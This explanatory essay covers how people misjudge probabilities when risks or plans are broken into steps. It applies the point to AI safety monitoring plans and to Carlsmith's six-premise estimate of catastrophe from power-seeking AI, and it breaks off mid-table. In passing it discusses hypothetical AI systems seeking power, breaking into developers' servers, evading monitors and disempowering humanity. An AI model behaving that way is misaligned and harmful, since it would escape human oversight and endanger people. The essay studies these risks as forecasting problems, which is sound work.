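Suppose a risk report lists eight pathways by which a new AI model could cause serious harm, and gives each a probability of 1%. The chance that at least one happens is 8% if no two can happen together, about 7.7% (1 − 0.99⁸) if they are independent, and only 1% if they always happen together. The report needs to specify which case applies, and we assume the first here.

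None of these studies tested a report on AI risk, so the predictions below are inferences. Each prediction compares a list of dangers with a one-line statement of the same risk.

| Study | What a reader would probably conclude |
|---|---|
| Sloman and colleagues | About the same risk if the pathways are ones the reader would have thought of anyway, and a lower risk if they are obscure and unconvincing |
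| Redden and Frederick | A lower risk if the reader already knows all eight pathways |
| Biswas and colleagues | No clear prediction for a reader, but a reviewer who had to think up the pathways might give a lower estimate if the last few were hard to find |
| Karmarkar and Kupor | A risk below 8%, because eight low numbers make harm seem unlikely |
| Ingendahl and colleagues | About 8% for most readers who notice the total, and perhaps 1% for a few who average the numbers |

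If a fifth of readers averaged the eight figures and the rest added them correctly, the mean estimate would be 6.6%. That is only a little below the correct 8%, but the readers who averaged would underestimate the risk by a factor of eight. Their error grows with the length of the list. Twenty mutually exclusive pathways at 1% each total 20%, but someone who averages them will still answer 1%.

The most important factor is probably whether the report gives a number for each pathway, because adding numbers was enough to reverse the list's effect in the flea experiment. If the company removed the percentages, the pathways' typicality and familiarity would matter more. Listing eight plausible pathways that a reader had overlooked should raise the judged risk, while listing eight far-fetched ones should lower it. If the reader already knows the plausible pathways, support theory predicts that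 listing them will raise the judged risk by drawing attention to them, Sloman and colleagues predict no change, and Redden and Frederick predict a decrease.

The effect of length alone is less clear. Separate percentages had a larger effect with 21 pathways than with two or seven, but they also had a slightly larger effect with two than with seven, and the scenarios differed in other ways. The totals in these three scenarios ranged from 58% to 96%, so we also don't know whether low numbers would make much difference to a total as low as 8%.

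The company could prevent much of the misreading by printing the 8% beside the list and explaining that it is the sum. The wording of the question matters too. In a supplementary experiment by Ingendahl and colleagues, separate percentages greatly lowered people's estimates of the chance of catching the infection from "a specific flea", but had no effect when the question was about "any type of flea". A regulator could ask reviewers for the probability of harm through any of the eight pathways.

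## Does writing out the steps make a plan look more likely to work?

Writing out a plan's steps can make success look more or less likely. If each step leads naturally to the next, the plan is easy to imagine, and people tend to find it convincing. But the list also shows how much work there is to do. The first effect is probably stronger when people judge their own plans, and the second when they check somebody else's.

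### Why a detailed story is convincing

In the best-known experiment on this, Tversky and Kahneman described a woman called Linda as 31, single, outspoken and very bright, a former philosophy student who cared deeply about discrimination. They asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85% of the students chose it.

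Tversky and Kahneman argue that people judge how well each statement fits Linda rather than how probable it is. Linda sounds like a feminist and not like a bank teller, so adding "feminist" to "bank teller" improves the fit. When a version of the problem described her only as a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone ranked the statements correctly.

A detail can also make an outcome seem more likely by giving it a cause. In 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting conference in Istanbul. One group gave an average probability of 0.14% that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability of the same suspension together with a Soviet invasion of Poland. Their average was 0.47%, over three times as high, although the suspension could also happen without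 an invasion.

Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely the two are together. A break in relations seems quite likely if Russia has just invaded Poland, and that impression raises people's estimate of the chance that both happen. Someone reading the monitoring plan from earlier sections could make the same mistake. The company seems very likely to withdraw the model once staff have recognised a warning as real, and the reader may take the 90% chance of that step as the chance that the whole chain succeeds, which is only 66%.

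Some details are more persuasive than others. In another problem, students thought a suspect more likely to have killed an employee "to prevent him from talking to the police" than to have killed an employee for any reason. Tversky and Kahneman found that a motive tends to have this effect if it explains the act well, seems fairly likely in itself and wouldn't have occurred to the reader. By analogy, an AI safety plan might gain the most credibility from a plausible step that its readers hadn't thought of.

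Yudkowsky argues in *Burdensome Details* that people average the plausibility of a story's claims when they should add up the implausibility. The essay measures implausibility in bits, each of which halves the probability. If one claim has a 1 in 2 chance (1 bit) and another has a 1 in 16 chance even if the first is true (4 bits), the chance of both is 1 in 32 (5 bits). Someone who averages the bits gets 2.5, or a probability of about 18%, so the first claim makes the second look nearly three times as likely as it is. Several solid steps in a plan could make a very doubtful step look more likely to succeed in the same way.

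When a list of steps only restates the plan, a reader who finds the longer description more likely has given the same event two different probabilities, though this doesn't break the conjunction rule.

### Did people misread the question?

Misreading may explain part of the original result of the Linda experiment, but probably not most of it. A common objection is that students may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist, since the other option mentioned feminism. That would make their answer sensible. Tversky and Kahneman tested this by asking 119 other students to rate the probability of each statement separately on a nine-point scale, which gave them less reason to read the statements as alternatives. Even so, 82% rated the feminist bank teller as more likely. When the researchers reworded the plain statement to make clear that Linda might or might not be a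 feminist, the figure fell to 57%.

Doctors made the same mistake when they ranked a patient's possible symptoms by likelihood. On average, 91% ranked an unlikely symptom combined with a likely one as more likely than the unlikely symptom alone. When asked how they had read the task, 60 of the 62 doctors who answered said they understood that the patient could have other symptoms too.

Another possibility is that people take "probable" to mean something like "believable". Tversky and Kahneman avoided the word in a betting game with a die that had four green faces and two red ones. Players won $25 if the sequence of colours they chose came up in 20 rolls. One sequence was the same as another but with an extra green at the start, so it could win only if the shorter one did too. Among the 125 students who played for real money, 65% bet on the longer sequence, presumably because its mix of colours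 was closer to the die's.

The Istanbul result is harder to interpret. Yudkowsky points out in *Conjunction Fallacy* that each group of forecasters saw only one statement, so none of them could have read "suspension" as "suspension without an invasion". But this also means that no forecaster gave two inconsistent answers. Those who read about Poland may have learned of a route to a diplomatic break that the others had overlooked, and reasonably given a higher estimate. In that case, the other group's estimate of 0.14% was too low. Similarly, a reader of an AI safety plan might become more optimistic because the steps show a workable route, which is a good reason to change an estimate.

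Statistical training and a change in wording both make this mistake less common. Among 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, only 36% rated the feminist bank teller as more likely than the bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman also found that people make the mistake much less often when they estimate how many people in a group fit each description rather than how probable each description is. A safety plan that describes what would happen to 10,000 companies might therefore mislead readers less than one that gives percentages, though these experiments didn't test safety plans.

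### Imagining that everything goes well

The planning fallacy gives people another reason to find their own plans convincing. It is the tendency to expect one's own project to go better or faster than similar projects have gone, even when one knows how those projects turned out. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked 37 psychology students who were close to finishing their honours theses when they expected to finish. The 33 who finished during the study had expected to take 33.9 days on average, but took 55.5. Only 30% of the students finished by the date they had predicted, and fewer than half finished by the date they had predicted "if everything went as poorly as it possibly could".

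The students believed their predictions. In a second study, people were on average 74% certain they would finish a piece of academic work by the time they predicted, but only 37% did.

Buehler and colleagues recorded students thinking aloud as they made these predictions about a school project. On average, 71% of a student's thoughts were about plans for the work and how it would progress. Only 3% were about problems that might come up, and 1% about problems with earlier work. This is good evidence about how people plan, but weaker evidence about why their predictions are wrong, because the researchers found no link between what students said and how accurate their predictions were. But so few students mentioned past projects that the study could hardly have detected a benefit from doing so.

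Planning in more detail doesn't necessarily make people's predictions more realistic. In *Backward planning*, Wiese, Buehler and Griffin (2016) say that imagined plans tend to include a few central steps and leave out the rest, and that people plan for success rather than failure. They cite a 2003 study by Buehler and Griffin in which asking people for a detailed, concrete plan made their predictions even more optimistic.

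The planning fallacy may be weaker for unfamiliar work, which would matter for AI safety research. Roy and Christenfeld (2007) found that people did not underestimate how long a task would take if it was new to them. They argue that people underestimate familiar tasks partly because they remember them as shorter than they were. But an honours thesis is also new to the student writing it, and the students Buehler and colleagues studied finished three weeks later than they predicted. The results may differ because Roy and Christenfeld studied how long a task takes, while Buehler and colleagues studied when people finish. Wiese and colleagues explain that the finishing date also depends on interruptions, other commitments and procrastination, and that people are more optimistic about it than about how long the task will take.

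Finishing late can amount to failure if an AI safety plan has a deadline. Suppose a team expects to take nine months to build a monitor for a model that its company will release in a year. If the team underestimated as badly as the thesis students did, the monitor would take almost 15 months. The team could complete every step and still leave the model unmonitored for almost three months after its release.

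### Lists that show how much work there is

Justin Kruger and Matt Evans used support theory to argue in 2004 that people underestimate how long a task will take partly because they don't think of everything it involves. They asked people how many days their Christmas shopping would take, and those who first listed everyone they were buying for gave higher estimates overall. They also used two other tasks, preparing for a date and formatting a document, which involved adding italics, punctuation and special characters.

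Peetz, Buehler and colleagues report in *Bigger Not Better* that listing a task's parts consistently made people's predictions less optimistic, though it usually didn't make people better at telling which tasks would take longer. However, Wiese and colleagues cite two 1997 papers in which similar methods didn't work, and Huang (2021) found in *Unpacking Planning Fallacy* that breaking down a to-do list didn't reduce the planning fallacy among online workers.

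The results may be mixed partly because the effect depends on which parts the list names. In *Unpacking Estimates of Task Duration*, Hadjichristidis, Summers and Thomas asked Italian students to estimate how long a task would take. Some questions named one or two parts of the task, followed by a phrase such as "among other things". The correct answer was the same whichever parts the question named.

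| Task | Part named in the question | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Formatting a dictionary entry | None | 8.5 minutes |
| Formatting a dictionary entry | Adding italics and bold | 6.2 minutes |
| Formatting a dictionary entry | Adding special phonetic characters | 12.7 minutes |
| Preparing for a date, first group | None | 58 minutes |
| Preparing for a date, first group | Taking off jogging clothes | 74 minutes |
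| Preparing for a date, first group | Putting on the chosen outfit | 49 minutes |
| Preparing for a date, second group | None | 49 minutes |
| Preparing for a date, second group | Taking a shower | 65 minutes |
| Preparing for a date, second group | Getting dressed | 58 minutes |

In the formatting task, naming a quick part made the whole job seem quicker, while naming a slow part made it seem slower. In the task of preparing for a date, the part's position seemed to matter. Hadjichristidis and colleagues suggest that people who start from the first step imagine the rest of the task in more detail than people who start from the last. In a follow-up with 67 people, those who had read about the first step, taking off their jogging clothes, reported picturing the preparations in more detail, which supports this explanation.

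Naming a typical part, such as a shower, made no statistically significant difference, but it may still have had an effect. Estimates in the second date group ranged from 49 to 65 minutes, and the gap between naming a shower and naming nothing was about as large as the gap for the jogging clothes in the first group.

If these results carry over to AI safety plans, a summary that mentions only the easy steps of a research project, such as publishing the findings, will make the project seem quicker than a summary that mentions no steps. Including a hard step, such as collecting thousands of examples of dangerous behaviour, would make it seem slower.

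The effect of listing more steps can also depend on whether people attribute the outcome to chance or skill. Carney and Ülkümen, in *Completion Time Estimates Under Epistemic versus Aleatory Uncertainty*, asked 1,150 people how long a recipe would take to cook. Everyone first read an article that presented cooking as either a game of chance or a game of skill, then saw the recipe in 5 steps or the same instructions divided into 15. The longer version raised time estimates only among people who had read that cooking was a game of chance. Carney and Ülkümen suggest that people see extra steps as more chances for something to go wrong when the outcome seems random, but as helpful instructions when it seems to depend on knowledge and skill.

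The effect is also weaker for tasks further in the future. In the five studies in *Tempering optimistic bias in temporal predictions*, Moher found that breaking a task into steps affected estimates less if the task was in the distant future, because people thought about its steps more abstractly. Many alignment plans depend on work that nobody will start for years, so listing their later steps may do little to make them seem harder.

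### Longer lists and larger budgets

A list that makes people less optimistic may not make their predictions more accurate. Peetz and colleagues asked people to predict their own spending. Some listed their expected expenses before predicting the total, and the others listed them afterwards. The amounts below are averages in dollars.

| Spending on | Predicted, no list first | Actually spent | Predicted, list first | Actually spent |
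|---|---|---|---|---|
| A week, first study | 83 | 131 | 170 | 173 |
| A weekend | 60 | 73 | 117 | 79 |
| A vacation | 416 | 489 | 624 | 517 |
| A week, last study | 112 | 150 | 179 | 180 |
| One event, last study | 48 | 51 | 105 | 80 |

For a normal week, people who didn't make a list before predicting their spending greatly underestimated it, while those who did were almost exactly right. For a single event, people without a list were nearly right, and those who made one predicted 31% more than they spent. The weekend and the vacation fell in between, with people without a list underestimating somewhat and people with one overestimating by a larger amount.

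The good results for a normal week were partly luck. In the first study, people bought only about half of the items they had listed, but purchases they had forgotten to list roughly made up for the listed items they didn't buy. Making a list first also didn't consistently help identify who would spend the most. The correlation between predicted and actual spending was lower with the list in three of the five comparisons and higher in the other two.

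A funder who asks every AI safety team for an itemised plan could have the same problem. Itemising would probably raise most teams' estimates of time and cost, which would correct the estimates that had been too optimistic but make the others too pessimistic. The funder's figures would be more realistic on average, but the funder might be no better at choosing between teams.

### Planning backwards

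The order in which people write the steps can change their predictions even when all the plans are detailed. In the first of four experiments by Wiese and colleagues, 232 students imagined that it was 2 p.m. and they had a dinner date at 8 p.m. They filled in a half-hourly timeline of their preparations. One group worked backwards from 8 p.m., another worked forwards from 2 p.m., and a third could use any order.

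In all four experiments, people who planned backwards predicted later finish times than the other groups did. The fourth experiment also recorded actual finish times, and people who had planned backwards underestimated theirs by less. Wiese and colleagues suggest that working backwards disrupts the smooth story people usually tell themselves, so they notice more obstacles, interruptions and competing demands.

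The same could happen with the monitoring plan. Someone who plans backward from the company withdrawing the model in time has to ask who would give the order, whether that person could be asleep or on a plane, and how the warning reached them. Someone who starts with the monitor may get to the end without asking these questions, because each step seems to lead to the next. This is an inference from experiments on everyday tasks, but an AI company could easily test it by having two groups of staff plan the same project in opposite directions.

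### Trying to explain how it works

Writing out steps might also lower people's confidence by showing them how little they understand. In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil reported that people rated their understanding of everyday devices lower after trying to explain how the devices worked. They called people's initial overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. Fernbach and colleagues (2013) believe that trying to explain something makes people notice how complicated it is.

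*Political extremism is supported by an illusion of understanding* tested whether people overestimate how well they understand government policies. People who explained in detail how a policy would work rated their understanding lower and became more moderate in their views. Listing reasons for supporting or opposing the policy didn't have these effects. If this held for AI safety, a company's staff should become less sure of a plan when asked to explain how a monitor's warning would lead to the withdrawal of a model, but not when asked why monitoring is a good idea.

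The political result has not replicated well. *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation* (Crawford and Ruscio, 2021) repeated two of the experiments in three preregistered studies with 306, 405 and 343 people, and none of the key effects was statistically significant. FORRT, an organisation that records replications, lists one other attempt, by Walker and colleagues in 2023, which also failed. FORRT quotes the Walker study's finding that people took more extreme positions when they put their understanding of a policy into words.

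These replications are mainly evidence against the claim that explaining a policy moderates people's views. Explaining it could still lower their ratings of their own understanding. After explaining an AI safety plan, an author might therefore rate their understanding of it lower and still be just as sure that it will work.

### The author and the outside reader

None of these studies tested AI safety plans, so any prediction about such plans is an inference. The most relevant evidence is another experiment by Buehler and colleagues, which compared people's predictions about themselves with observers' predictions about them. Students had to complete a computer assignment that took about an hour. On average, they expected to finish it in 5.5 days but took 6.8. Each of 123 observers read about one student and predicted when that student would finish. Their average prediction was 8.5 days, so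 they were too pessimistic by slightly more than the students had been too optimistic.

Of the observers who had read a student's plans but not the student's past record, 59% mentioned problems that might come up, compared with 10% of the students. Buehler and colleagues suggest that the students were working out how to finish, while the observers were deciding whether to believe them.

For someone writing an AI safety research plan, the persuasive effect of a coherent sequence should usually be stronger. Authors tend to imagine the steps going well and often want the plan to succeed. They may also believe that the outcome depends mostly on their own skill, in which case Carney and Ülkümen's results suggest that extra steps won't make the project seem longer. The main exception is authors who haven't thought the plan through. Writing it down could reveal weeks of overlooked work, especially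 if they work backwards from the result.

For an outside reviewer, the amount of work should usually matter more, because the reviewer is already looking for problems and every additional step is another place to find one. A long plan may therefore make its author more confident and its reviewer less confident, even if they agree about what each step involves.

The prediction for reviewers is less certain than the one for authors. Observers who read only a student's plans predicted 8.0 days, while those who read only the student's past record predicted 8.8. This difference could be chance, but it might mean that plans persuade outsiders a little. Most of those plans were only about a sentence long, much shorter than any serious AI safety plan. The forecasters in Istanbul were outsiders too, with no stake in whether Russia invaded Poland, yet they gave the more detailed story a higher estimate.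 They were judging a story about the future rather than checking a plan, so an AI safety plan written as a narrative may persuade outsiders more than the same plan written as a list of tasks.

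## What goes wrong when the probabilities of a plan's steps are multiplied?

Multiplication is the right way to combine the probabilities of steps that must all happen, but people often multiply the wrong numbers. The usual mistakes make the outcome of those steps look less likely than it is, so a safety plan looks too risky when its steps are listed, and a catastrophe looks too unlikely when the steps leading to it are listed.

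### Six stages of doom

In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver wrote that Donald Trump would have to get through six stages to win the Republican presidential nomination. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* lists them as the free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, Iowa and New Hampshire, winnowing, delegate accumulation and the endgame. Silver gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each stage. Multiplying six 50% chances gives 1 in 64, so Silver put Trump's chance of the nomination at about 2%.

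By March 2016, Trump had passed the first four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets implied 74%. Yudkowsky used this gap to illustrate the "multiple-stage fallacy", his name for breaking an event into stages, giving each a probability and multiplying them to get a misleadingly small number.

Trump won the nomination, and Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* quotes Silver admitting that "we basically got the Republican race wrong". The result doesn't prove that 2% was unreasonable in August, because unlikely things sometimes happen, and Yudkowsky accepts that a low estimate might have made sense then. The 25% is harder to defend, because it gives a candidate who has just won four contests in a row only an even chance in the next. Princeton Election Consortium's *Did data journalism lose* argues that observers could have recognised Trump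 as a serious contender by January 2016, and that the six-stage theory had committed Silver's website to "a wrong path".

### Where the low numbers come from

Yudkowsky's main objection is that each probability has to be conditional on the earlier stages going well. Suppose a forecaster in August thought Trump was equally likely to be a strong candidate, who passes any stage 90% of the time, or a weak one, who passes 10% of the time. Judged separately, each stage is one Trump has a 50% chance of passing. But a weak candidate would probably fail the first stage, so if Trump passes it, he is probably strong, and his chance of passing the second is 82%. It rises to 89% at the third and about 90% after that. The correct chance of passing all six is 27%, which is 17 times the 1.6% the forecaster would get by multiplying six 50% chances.

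The same mistake could affect the risk estimate for the company's monitoring plan from earlier sections, though less severely. Suppose half of companies are well run and complete each step 99% of the time, while the rest do so 81% of the time. The average for each step is 90%, and multiplying that across four steps gives a 66% chance of success, or a 34% risk of failure. The correct risk is 30%, because a company that has completed the early steps is more likely to be well run, and so more likely to complete the later ones.

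Knowing the rule may not be enough. Yudkowsky argues that people who only imagine Trump winning four stages revise their opinion of him much less than people who watch it happen.

A second mistake is to treat a stage as necessary when there is a way around it. Trump won so many delegates in the fifth stage that the sixth, a fight at the party convention, never took place. If a candidate who passed the fifth stage had an even chance of avoiding that fight, Silver should have given the sixth stage 75% instead of 50%, and his answer should have been 2.3% instead of 1.6%. Yudkowsky didn't think this mattered much in Silver's case, but it matters more when there are ways around several stages.

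The third mistake is to avoid probabilities close to 0% or 100%. Suppose a project has ten steps, each with a 99% chance of success given the earlier ones, so the whole project has a 90% chance of success. A reader who thinks 99% sounds overconfident and uses 95% instead will get 60%. With twenty steps, the correct answer is 82%, but the reader will get 36%. Yudkowsky adds that people who have read about the dangers of overconfidence are especially likely to make this mistake, and that a sceptic who wants a low answer will be tempted to list more steps.

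Costello and Watts's model of noisy memory, described earlier, is one possible explanation for the third mistake. In the model, people who misread 5% of their memories estimate a 90% chance as 86% on average. Multiplying four such estimates gives the monitoring plan a 55% chance of success. If the same people judged the whole plan directly, their average estimate would be 64%, much closer to the correct 66%. Nobody has tested this prediction on safety plans.

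### Kaufman's defence

Yudkowsky also criticised Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics would work, meaning that future doctors could revive a person frozen after death. He called Kaufman's long list of things that could go wrong an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious example" of the fallacy. Kaufman replied to each charge in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016).

Kaufman's estimates were already conditional. For example, the probability that the cryonics organisation would go out of business assumed that society hadn't collapsed first. Kaufman had considered other routes to revival and thought them too unlikely to matter. The third charge was partly fair. An early version had so many categories for "other" problems that they added up to a 75% chance of failure, but Kaufman had since corrected this. Kaufman had hoped that cryonics would work and had planned to sign up if the estimate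 was high enough, and so denied being a motivated sceptic.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's post found a remaining weakness in Kaufman's figures, which gave only about a 3% chance that a person would be frozen successfully and stay frozen. If that did happen, one likely explanation would be that cryonics had become large and successful, which would make most of the later problems less likely. It is hard to revise each of the roughly 30 probabilities on Kaufman's list for surprises like this.

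Kaufman also defends multiplying probabilities in general. Businesses often predict how many visitors to a website will buy something by estimating the share who complete each step and multiplying, which Kaufman says works much better than guessing the overall rate. But a business can count thousands of visitors at each step, and the resulting rates are already conditional on the earlier steps, because only people who completed one step can reach the next. Nobody has such counts for the steps of an AI safety plan.

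### Is it really a fallacy?

The rule for multiplying conditional probabilities, given earlier for two events, is valid for any number of them, however closely related:

P(A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × … × P(Aₙ | A₁ and … and Aₙ₋₁).

If the answer is wrong, either one of the probabilities was wrong or the listed steps weren't all necessary for the outcome. Another commenter on Yudkowsky's post worried that calling the method a fallacy lets critics dismiss an estimate just because it has several stages, without finding a mistake in it.

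That complaint is reasonable, but long chains of probabilities are still more prone to error than short ones if the errors all go in the same direction. If someone underestimates each of ten probabilities by 5%, their product will be about 40% too low. Assessors who multiply their confidence in the many subclaims of a safety case have the same problem. Errors in both directions partly cancel out, so the critics' argument depends on people consistently giving estimates that are too close to 50%.

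### Five steps to safety, five steps to catastrophe

Suppose a critic lists five steps that a safety plan needs and gives each an 80% chance of succeeding if the earlier ones do. Multiplying these gives a 33% chance that all five succeed, so the critic puts the risk at 67%. The company then lists five steps that a catastrophe needs, also gives each an 80% chance, and puts the risk at 33%. Both multiply correctly, using the same number of steps and the same probabilities.

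The critic's and the company's calculations can't both be right. If safety requires all five of the critic's steps and catastrophe requires all five of the company's, with each step at 80%, then each outcome has a probability of at most 33%. But one or the other must happen, so the two probabilities must add up to 100%. Either some of the steps aren't necessary, or some of the 80% figures are too low.

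Imagining 10,000 worlds shows where the disagreement comes from.

| What happens | Worlds | Critic's verdict | Company's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step of the safety plan works | 3,277 | Safe | Safe |
| Every step towards catastrophe happens | 3,277 | Catastrophe | Catastrophe |
| Neither list is completed | 3,446 | Catastrophe | Safe |

In the third row, part of the safety plan has failed, but a step on the path to catastrophe hasn't happened either. Perhaps the monitor missed a warning sign, but the model never tried to seize power. The critic assumes all these worlds end badly and the company assumes they all end well, though neither has given a reason. Choosing which list of steps to multiply therefore also means choosing how these worlds are assumed to end. A reader who thought half of them would end badly would put the risk at 50%.

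### Too many routes to disaster

The opposite mistake is to list many routes to an outcome, any of which would be enough, and give each a modest probability. With ten independent routes to disaster at 10% each, the chance of disaster is 65%. If a more careful judge would give each route 1%, the chance is about 10%. People reluctant to go as low as 1% will therefore overestimate the total, just as people reluctant to go as high as 99% underestimate the chance that every step in a chain happens.

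The routes may also tend to happen together, which lowers the total probability, as with the eight pathways in the earlier example of a risk report. Some of them may also not be enough to cause a disaster. If a model broke into its developer's servers, for example, several more things would have to go wrong before it could harm millions of people.

Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives an example in which humanity must survive superintelligent AI in 2026, then in 2027, and so on for a century. Someone who knows little about a year like 2093 might think a 99% chance of survival sounds reasonable, but using that figure for every year gives a 63% chance that AI kills everyone within the century. If the same person divided the century into months and still used 99% for each, humanity's chance of survival would be about 6 in a million.

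### Carlsmith's six premises

Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) is the best-known attempt to multiply the probabilities of the steps to an AI catastrophe. It gives a probability to each of six premises, conditional on the earlier ones being true. Their product is the probability that by 2070, AI systems that seek power will have caused an existential catastrophe, meaning one that destroys humanity's long-term potential.

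Two other sets of estimates for the same premises help show how the method behaves. Nate Soares, who later wrote a book with Yudkowsky, gave quick estimates in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021). The forecasting company Good Judgment also asked superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events, for theirs. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* reports their median answers from May 2023.

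| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can build, at a reasonable cost, highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand how to gain power | 65% | 85% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 100% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power but still look attractive to use | 40% | 90% | 58% |
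| Some of these systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% | 25% |
| They permanently disempower almost all of humanity | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% | 40% |
| All six multiplied | 5% | 69% | 0.2% |

Carlsmith treated the 5% as very rough. Low and high guesses for the premises gave answers from about 0.1% to 40%, and by May 2022 his estimate had risen to more than 10%. Small changes to the premises' probabilities can produce an increase of that size, since adding ten percentage points to each of the middle four raises the answer from 5% to 10%.

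Soares thinks Carlsmith's method makes the answer much too low. People who try to look reasonably uncertain about every step will give answers near 50%, so a six-step argument will come out near 1.6% and a three-step argument near 12.5%, whatever the argument is about. Carlsmith's 5% lies between these figures, which suggests that this problem may have affected it. But Carlsmith's six probabilities aren't all close to 50%, and six equal probabilities would each have to be about 61% to give the same product. The problem could still have lowered some of them.

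Soares's answers are better evidence that the number of steps matters. Carlsmith's appendix condenses the argument into three premises, to which Soares gave 85%, 95% and 95%, or 77% overall. Soares then predicted a lower figure with six premises, and got 69%. These were quick guesses by one person who expected the result, but they suggest that knowing about the fallacy doesn't fully prevent it. Carlsmith's answer was about 5% with either three or six premises, but Carlsmith had deliberately made the two versions consistent, which makes their agreement less informative.

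Carlsmith anticipated these criticisms in the report, warning that people may not revise their estimates enough when they imagine the earlier premises being true, and that they may be reluctant to give high probabilities. Carlsmith also notes that a catastrophe could happen even if some premises are false. For instance, someone might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith therefore calls the 5% a lower bound, and would add perhaps a percentage point or two for such cases.

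But Carlsmith argues that using fewer premises can hide how many things have to happen. In a reply to Soares, Carlsmith gives the example of someone who wins the lottery and is then struck by lightning while being eaten by a shark. A forecaster should multiply the probabilities of those events. Carlsmith thinks an argument has a true number of separate conditions, and a good list of premises should match it. If a single factor would make several steps more likely, it should be a premise too. For example, Silver might have started by asking whether Trump was an unusually effective campaigner.

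That advice applies to Carlsmith's argument as events unfold. A reader who now considers the first two premises settled would get a 10% risk by multiplying the other four probabilities. Whether those probabilities should also rise, as in the Trump example, depends on why the first two premises came true. Carlsmith points out that how soon AI arrives has little to do with how easy it is to align. But if powerful AI arrived because companies racing to build it ignored warnings, we would have reason to expect them to ignore later warnings too.

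### Which side has to get everything right?

Soares also objects to the choice of outcome. Carlsmith lists what must happen for a catastrophe, so humanity survives if any of the six premises is false. Carlsmith's appendix rewrites the argument in positive terms but keeps this structure, so a 5% chance of catastrophe becomes a 95% chance of survival. Someone who assigned 50% to each part of the positive version would put the chance of survival at 63 in 64.

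Soares suggests also writing a list of things that survival requires. In one example, humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare (50%), a fairly easy technical problem (75%), and competent researchers who take the danger seriously (60%). Multiplying these probabilities gives a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares made up the numbers to show how the choice of list affects the answer. Carlsmith replies that the example depends mostly on whether survival needs all three. For instance, competent researchers might solve an easy problem in 15 years.

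Eli Lifland raises a similar concern in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Lifland says Carlsmith asks how the world might avoid a catastrophe, when the better question is how it could reach a state in which a catastrophe is extremely unlikely. A world that narrowly avoids disaster in 2069 counts as a success under the first question but not the second.

*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* contrasts Carlsmith's argument for AI risk, which requires six conditions to all be true, with a 2022 essay by Soares in which any one of several conditions can cause a catastrophe. Soares's essay avoids the multiple-stage fallacy, but its readers have to watch for the opposite mistake of counting too many routes to catastrophe.

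### Multiplied estimates and direct ones

The superforecasters' answers to the six premises multiply to about 0.2%, but their overall estimate of the same risk was 1%. We would expect this gap if multiplying made the result too low.

Multiplying a group's median probabilities can give a different result from the group's median overall probability, even if every member is consistent. Suppose three forecasters judge two premises. The first gives 90% and 40%, the second gives 40% and 90%, and the third gives 40% to both. The median for each premise is 40%, and multiplying the medians gives 16%. But the forecasters' overall probabilities are 36%, 36% and 16%, so their median is 36%.

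The superforecasters also answered a differently worded question. They gave a 40% chance that somebody would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070, and a 6% chance that, if so, out-of-control AGI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. These imply a risk of 2.4%, over ten times the product of the six premises' probabilities. The figure should be higher, because this question allows an extra 130 years for the catastrophe and doesn't require every premise to be true. The wording may also have made a difference, since the group gave an 80% chance that the AI systems in Carlsmith's first premise would be possible by 2070, but only 40% for AGI. Carlsmith notes that the definitions differ, but leaves open whether they differ enough to justify the gap.

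A survey of 42 people in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* found a smaller difference. They answered questions about similar steps, without the 2070 deadline, and also estimated the risk directly. The direct estimates averaged 23.2%, while multiplying the average answers for each step gave 18.7%. Among the 14 people who described themselves as at least marginally expert, the figures were 39.1% and 29.6%.

Averaging across people can also create a gap between the multiplied estimate and the direct one, even when everyone is consistent. Suppose a pessimist gives 90% to each of two steps and an optimist gives 10% to each. The average for each step is 50%, and multiplying the two averages gives 25%. But the pessimist's own overall estimate is 81% and the optimist's is 1%, for an average of 41%. To show that multiplying biases people, a study would have to compare each person's direct estimate with the product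 of their own answers for the steps.

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* also argues that uncertainty about the steps makes a low risk more likely than people realise. Suppose there are five steps, and each is equally likely to have a true probability of 10% or 90%. If these are independent, the risk averages 3%, but about four times in five it is below 1%, because two low probabilities are enough to bring the product under 1%. A person who needs a single figure should still use the 3%. If one hidden factor, such as how hard alignment is, made all five probabilities high or all five low, the average risk would be 30%. The argument is therefore strongest if the uncertainties are unrelated, which Yudkowsky and Soares doubt.

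### Bentham's Bulldog and the shutdown

The dispute resumed when the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, and estimated a 2.6% risk that misaligned AI would kill or disempower everyone. Harms replied at length, about ten years after Yudkowsky named the fallacy.

Bulldog lists five things that could prevent a catastrophe and gives each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones have failed:

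| What could prevent a catastrophe | Chance that it does |
|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds AI that could take over | 10% |
| Ordinary training methods make the AI safe | 70% |
| Better alignment methods make it safe | 70% |
| A near miss leads humanity to shut it down | 60% |
| The AI isn't able to defeat humanity | 20% |

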